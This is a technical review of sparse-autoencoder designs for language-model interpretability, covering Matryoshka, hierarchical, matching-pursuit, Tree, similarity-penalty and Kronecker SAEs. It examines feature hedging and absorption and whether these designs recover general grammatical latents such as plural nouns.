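To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and gave an unmodified copy the same extra training. If the old latents' decoder directions had included parts of features that lacked their own latents, they should lose those parts once the new latents could represent those features. In one example, a new latent learned to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction represented "rel", an attribute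 that such links use.

Hedging remained above the chance level even in dictionaries of 65,536 latents, but it was far stronger in those with 4,096 or fewer. The first groups of Matryoshka SAEs are well within that range. The measurements come from ordinary SAEs, so the conclusion that inner groups are affected in the same way is based on their size and on toy models.

Hedging damages a latent differently from absorption. A plural latent that leans slightly towards "years" still fires on "dogs", so its recall can remain high. Its precision may suffer, however, because it may respond to part of a word's meaning where the category is absent. Adding its direction to the model's activations will also add some of that meaning. A mixture is arguably not always a mistake. In the example with two children, 80% of the parent's cases include one of them, so a direction through the middle of the data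 is a reasonable summary of the category, even though it isn't the feature that generated the data.

### Balancing the two errors

Hedging and absorption change the encoder in opposite ways. Hedging makes the general latent respond more strongly when a child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. The proposed fix is to weight the loss of each prefix so that the two effects cancel. Shorter prefixes usually get smaller weights. In the "dogs" example, giving the short prefix a weight of $\beta$ changes the condition for keeping the general latent active to

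$$\lambda < \frac{\beta}{1 + \beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the limit is 0.5, as before, and at $\beta = 0.25$ it is 0.2. Putting less weight on the short prefix reduces the incentive to hedge but allows more absorption.

In a toy model with three children, each present in 15% of the parent's cases, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect match to the true features. With children at 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best compromise, about 0.17, some of the most common child was still mixed into the parent's latent, and there was still some absorption of the rarest. Word frequencies are far more uneven than these, so one weight per group is unlikely to balance every noun in the plural category. *Feature Hedging* suggests learning a separate balance for each latent, but doesn't test it.

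The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with ten training runs for each setting. They multiplied the weight by a constant factor from each prefix to the next shorter one. A factor of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. A factor of about 0.75, which leaves the shortest of the five prefixes with a weight of 0.32, did better than both on splitting, single-latent probing and one test of deleting concepts. Absorption stayed low. Higher factors did better on a second test of deleting concepts, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed when the two tests measure nearly the same ability.

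### From first letters to grammar

The argument for nested training applies when a general feature removes a lot of reconstruction error and many specific features never occur without it. "Plural noun" and "the word dogs" fit this description about as well as "starts with D" and "the word dogs". Grammatical number arguably fits better, since the model needs it to choose verb forms throughout ordinary text, while the first letter of a word only occasionally matters. If first-letter latents can survive in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, there is good reason to expect that a plural latent can too.

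The analogy is weaker for closed classes. Each letter begins thousands of tokens, so losing one word barely changes the category. The determiner class has only a few members, and one of them dominates, so it is more vulnerable to hedging, to strong child features and to child features in the same group as their parent.

A word's first letter also never changes with context, and whether it refers to a female seldom does. The existing results therefore can't show whether a Matryoshka SAE would have a latent that fires on "drinks" as a noun but not as a verb. Nested training might preserve a latent for words that are usually plural nouns without producing one for the grammatical category.

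A prefix can also hold only the features that most reduce its own error, and nothing in the loss favours categories that linguists recognise. The first group might learn "content word", which covers more tokens than "noun", or a mixture of number and topic. This is a reason to test the grammatical latent directly, even in an SAE with an excellent absorption score.

### Direct tests on parts of speech

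*Feature Hedging* tests this on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of English text. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each word and found the single latent that best identified each of seven tags: plural common nouns, determiners, personal pronouns, coordinating conjunctions, possessive endings, the word "to", and a combined tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. They chose parts of speech because such general features should appear in the earliest groups of a Matryoshka SAE and be especially prone to both absorption and hedging.

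This is the closest published test of the question for plural nouns. It compares ordinary SAEs, standard Matryoshka SAEs and balanced SAEs of the same size on the same layer, using only one latent per category. A factor of about 0.75 generally worked best for single-latent probing, but that result combines plural nouns with the other tags and the benchmark's unrelated tasks.

The choice of tags limits what a high score would mean. One of the seven tags covers a single word, plural nouns are the only open class, and singular nouns and verbs have no tag. If the comparison words came only from the seven tags, as the description suggests, a latent for nouns in general could identify "plural nouns" perfectly. The test also leaves out past tense, uses one dictionary size, and doesn't record which words each latent missed. It can show that nested training gives a category a better single latent,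 but not whether that latent misses common nouns.

The other evidence is less direct. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that Matryoshka SAEs will be much better than ordinary ones at finding parts of speech, and gives one example from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent in the first group of 128 roughly follows the combined tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, but the post calls the match very noisy, and hedging would produce such noise. One selected latent, reported without precision or recall figures, shows only that such latents can exist.

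Bhalla and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE with two groups as a baseline for Pythia-160m. When they plotted the activations of all its latents in two dimensions, tokens formed clear clusters by part of speech. If every word had only its own latent, "dogs" and "cats" would have nothing in common and shouldn't cluster together, so some latents must cover many words. But many narrow noun latents that cover overlapping sets of words could produce the same clusters as one general latent. A study like the large one by Bondielli and colleagues would distinguish these cases more clearly, but theirs used an ordinary TopK dictionary, and no comparable study has used a Matryoshka one.

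### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, the largest public collection of Matryoshka SAEs, could support a much better test. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that these dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models use Matryoshka training to help SAEs detect more useful concepts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model, the residual-stream SAEs come in four sizes, from about 16,000 to a million latents, each at three levels of sparsity. A researcher could follow a latent for the plural through a 64-fold increase in dictionary size without changing the model or layer.

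The technical paper reports no test of absorption or grammar. It describes whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting as an open question that the collection might help answer, so its use of the method is not independent evidence that it works for coarse categories.

Another part of the training makes these SAEs unsuitable for the broadest categories. McDougall and colleagues penalized latents that fire very often, and a strong version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Nouns make up about 17% of the words and punctuation marks in the text Bondielli and colleagues used to train their probes. If tokens follow similar proportions, a latent limited to 10% of them could have a recall of at most about 0.6 for nouns, even if it fired only on nouns. The penalty would also remove broad content-word latents like those Sun and colleagues found in Gemma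 2 2B.

The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 rules out a single latent for nouns at every dictionary size, so failing to find one would not show that absorption or nested training was the cause. Plural nouns and past-tense verbs are rare enough to stay under the penalty's frequency limit, so they make better test cases.

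## Do other hierarchical autoencoders recover coarse categories?

Several other designs reduce the absorption of first-letter features, but nobody appears to have tested them on number, tense or part of speech. Their published examples mostly group words by topic, meaning or spelling. Designs that arrange latents in a tree also fit grammar poorly, because a tree allows each latent only one parent, and a latent for "dogs" belongs under both "dog" and "plural noun".

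### A small dictionary inside each latent

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built that relation into a hierarchical SAE. Its top level consists of ordinary latents, each with its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents that can fire only when the top-level latent is active.

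The design follows earlier evidence that a language model represents a specific concept as a general one plus a correction. "Corgi", for example, is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The reconstruction has the same form:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K(x)} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, g_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

$K(x)$ is the set of 32 top-level latents that respond most strongly to the activation $x$. Each contributes its activation $z_j$ times its decoder direction $d_j$. In the second term, which is the correction, $V_j$ compresses $x$ to four or eight dimensions, the small SAE $g_j$ keeps one sublatent, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size.

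Both levels train together. The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, with small penalties for sparsity and overlap. Without the second error term, the top-level latents could end up only turning their small dictionaries on and off.

This removes part of the incentive for absorption. Sublatents don't count towards the 32, so a "dogs" sublatent under "plural noun" doesn't take the place of another latent, and it can fire only when its parent does. However, a different top-level latent can still carry the plural direction, so that "plural noun" doesn't fire.

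Muchane and colleagues trained the SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia text in many languages. The hierarchical SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. Some of this gain is expected because each token can use up to 32 sublatents as well as its 32 latents. But the extra level adds little computation, and one version with 64 sublatents per latent matched an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation.

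First-letter absorption was lower than in the TopK SAEs and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. There was no comparison with Matryoshka SAEs.

The top-level latents also generalised somewhat better across languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary one. A grammatical latent that works across languages would add to this overlap, but so would latents for topics or punctuation.

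### What the published examples have in common

Most of the published top-level latents represent topics. One covers marriage, with sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another covers airports, with sublatents for American airports, the word "airport" and airport size. Other top-level latents represent sound or spelling, such as one for words that sound like "pay", with a sublatent for the token "Pey".

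The published example closest to a grammatical category is a latent for question words, with sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". This category is coarse, but it doesn't match a Universal Dependencies tag, since "who" is a pronoun and "where" is an adverb. None of the published examples is a top-level latent for nouns, plurals or past-tense verbs. The researchers selected the examples, though, so the dictionary may still contain such latents.

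Smaller dictionaries trained on the model's unembeddings, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token, hint that top-level latents don't separate singular from plural. One top-level latent responds most strongly to "girl", "girls" and "female", and another to "queue" and "queues". A third groups "tweet" with "tweeting". These latents respond to a word or its meaning across grammatical forms. The sublatents don't consistently separate the forms either, since one has both "girlfriend" and "girlfriends" among its strongest words. Some sublatents are related to their parent only by spelling, such as one for "Python" under a latent for "pit".

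The architecture may favour putting grammatical number under individual nouns. A "plural noun" latent with 16 sublatents has room for only 16 nouns, while a "dog" latent needs just two sublatents to distinguish "dog" from "dogs". Putting number under the noun also uses only one of the 32 top-level places, whereas separate latents for "dog" and "plural noun" use two. A thousand nouns could then have a thousand plural sublatents and no general plural latent. This is an inference from the architecture, but the "girl" and "queue" latents are consistent with it.

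### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the encoder chooses latents instead of giving latents parents. An ordinary encoder computes every activation from $x$ at once. The paper's matching-pursuit SAE first selects the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with $x$. It then subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder (the residual).

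Suppose the activation at "dogs" is $1.2p + d$, where the plural direction $p$ and the word-specific direction $d$ are again perpendicular and of length 1. If the dictionary has one latent for each, the first step compares dot products of 1.2 and 1 and selects the plural latent. This leaves $d$, so the second step selects the word's latent. If the activation is $p + 1.2d$, the word's latent is selected first and the plural latent second. Both latents fire in either case, so the order alone doesn't matter.

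The result changes if the dictionary also has a merged "dogs" latent with direction $(p+d)/\sqrt{2}$:

| Activation at "dogs" | Dot products in the first step | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2p + d$ | plural 1.2, word 1, merged 1.56 | merged | plural, at 0.1 |
| $3p + d$ | plural 3, word 1, merged 2.83 | plural | word, at 1 |

In the first row, the merged latent leaves a residual of only $0.1p - 0.1d$. The plural latent fires at a twelfth of the strength it should have, which is partial absorption. It comes first only if the plural part is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the word part.

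Matching pursuit therefore selects whichever direction explains most of the current activation, with no built-in bias toward general features. Limiting the number of steps also creates the usual incentive to form merged latents during training, because each one saves a step.

In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, using the same directions for the encoder and decoder prevented absorption. The matching-pursuit SAE in Costa and colleagues' synthetic test also shares these directions, but its subtraction step can still cause absorption by keeping the general latent off.

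### Good results on synthetic data, poor ones on GPT-2

Costa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial tree of 20 features, each a vector in a 20-dimensional space, with 11 parents and nine children. Three of the parents had three children each, and only one child of a parent could be active at a time. The researchers varied how similar features on the same level were, to see whether each SAE would recover both the tree and these similarities.

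| Similarity within a level | Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absorption | avoids absorption in some runs, but makes siblings point partly away from each other | exact recovery |
| 0.3 | absorption, with some similarities recovered | inconsistent | exact recovery |
| 0.6 | similarities only partly recovered | similarities lost | partial recovery |
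| 0.9 | poor recovery | poor recovery | keeps the tree but loses the similarities |

The comparison favours matching pursuit because the other SAEs had to match the data's true average of 1.36 active features per input. The matching-pursuit SAE could keep adding latents until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct or its choices stopped changing, so it had little to gain from merging a parent with its child. The 20 dimensions also leave room for all 20 features to be perpendicular, whereas many features in a language model have to overlap.

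Tests with more crowded features are less encouraging. *SynthSAEBench* found that matching-pursuit SAEs improve their reconstructions by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best of the designs tested but did significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on first-letter absorption and splitting. Their decoder directions were also more similar to one another, as we would expect if latents had merged.

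Costa and colleagues also trained their SAE on a small TinyStories model, but there they measured reconstruction and overlap, not absorption. They present the method as a way to study hierarchical features and don't claim that it is a better SAE overall. So far, its success on artificial trees is only weak evidence that it would recover a feature for plural nouns.

### Giving each latent one parent

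The Tree SAE enforces a stricter hierarchy over the whole dictionary. It divides the latents into two or four layers, and each latent either has one parent in an earlier layer or stands alone. A child's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is off. As in Matryoshka training, the loss sums the reconstruction errors measured after each layer. Training periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire on tokens with large remaining errors.

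In dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had absorption and splitting scores close to those of Matryoshka SAEs but had better reconstruction. They did better than Matryoshka SAEs at 6,000 latents and about the same at 49,000. Their main drawback was that many latents never fired.

The same work shows why two latents firing together is weak evidence that one is the parent of the other. One latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the usual test classified the political latent as its child. A latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Very broad grammatical latents, such as one for content words, could also be mistaken for parents of unrelated latents.

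The proposed check trains a probe to find the child's direction, then requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to it. By this standard, Tree SAEs had many more valid pairs than the other designs. But the check may be too strict for grammar, because the five latents closest to "dogs" could easily be about dogs, puppies and other pets, which would exclude a genuine plural latent.

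### Penalties on similar latents

A merged "dogs" latent points partly in the same direction as the general plural latent, so a penalty on similar directions can discourage absorption without a hierarchy. In *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), such a penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with ordinary SAEs.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also take account of how strongly the latents fire across a batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and penalise the pair by

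$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert f_i \rVert_2 + \lVert f_j \rVert_2\big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, and $\lVert f_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of latent $i$'s summed squared activations over the batch. Consider a batch with 100 plural nouns, 25 of which are "dogs", where the plural part and the word part both have strength 1:

| Arrangement | Total L1 cost | Sum of the two norms | Squared similarity | New penalty |
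|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 125 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged "dogs" latent | 110 | 15.7 | 0.5 | 7.9 |

The L1 penalty favours merging latents, but the new penalty favours keeping them separate. The sum of norms discourages merging less when one word dominates its category. If "the" makes up 55 of 100 determiners, the sum is 17.4 for separate latents and 17.2 for merged ones, so only the similarity term still discourages merging. Jin and colleagues also describe their theoretical guarantee as conditional, and the condition held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

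Neither penalty would have much effect on a latent as weakly aligned with the general direction as the one for "short". In *C²R*, the latent closest to "dogs" might be "dog" rather than "plural noun", and the comparison would then not directly protect the plural latent.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, *C²R* reduced absorption more than *OrtSAE* did, but Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rate. With 100 active latents per token, absorption averaged 0.19 for BatchTopK and 0.04 for Matryoshka over five runs. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately, but the difference was small. On a scale where 1 means the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, BatchTopK scored 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960.

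### Trees and crossed categories

Even a strict tree can represent "dogs" without splitting the plural, by activating "dog" in one branch and "plural noun" in another and adding their directions. But if the dictionary also has a latent for "dogs" whose parent is "dog", nothing in the tree requires "plural noun" to fire, so the "dogs" latent can absorb the plural direction.

A grid fits grammatical number better than a tree does. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design in which a latent can fire only when two simpler units, called pre-latents, both fire. If one side of the grid held "dog" and "cat" and the other held "singular" and "plural", the four latents would represent "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats". On Gemma 2 2B, this design had lower first-letter absorption than the baselines at L0 values from 8 to 64. It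 isn't known whether its pre-latents match grammatical categories. If they did, the general plural would be a pre-latent, and the latents would still combine number with something else, such as a particular noun.

| Design | Can "dogs" belong to both "dog" and "plural noun"? | What could still prevent a general plural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical SAE | only through two top-level latents | putting number under each noun uses fewer places |
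| Tree SAE | only through two branches | a "dogs" latent in one branch can absorb the other category |
| Matryoshka SAE | yes, since latents have no assigned parents | the early latents may represent other features or mixtures |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | yes, by choosing one latent after the other | a merged latent can come first |
| *OrtSAE* and *C²R* | yes, if the two directions differ enough | latents with only a small plural component escape the penalty |
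| Kronecker design | yes, as a combination of two pre-latents | the plural may exist only as a pre-latent |

Tense shows the limits of a tree more clearly, because English verbs can combine several categories in one word. "Was" is a form of "be", is past tense and is usually singular. A tree can put a latent for "was" under only one of these categories, and a two-way grid can cross only two. An autoencoder that uses matching pursuit or a similarity penalty could in principle represent "was" with three general latents, but neither method guarantees that those latents will form.
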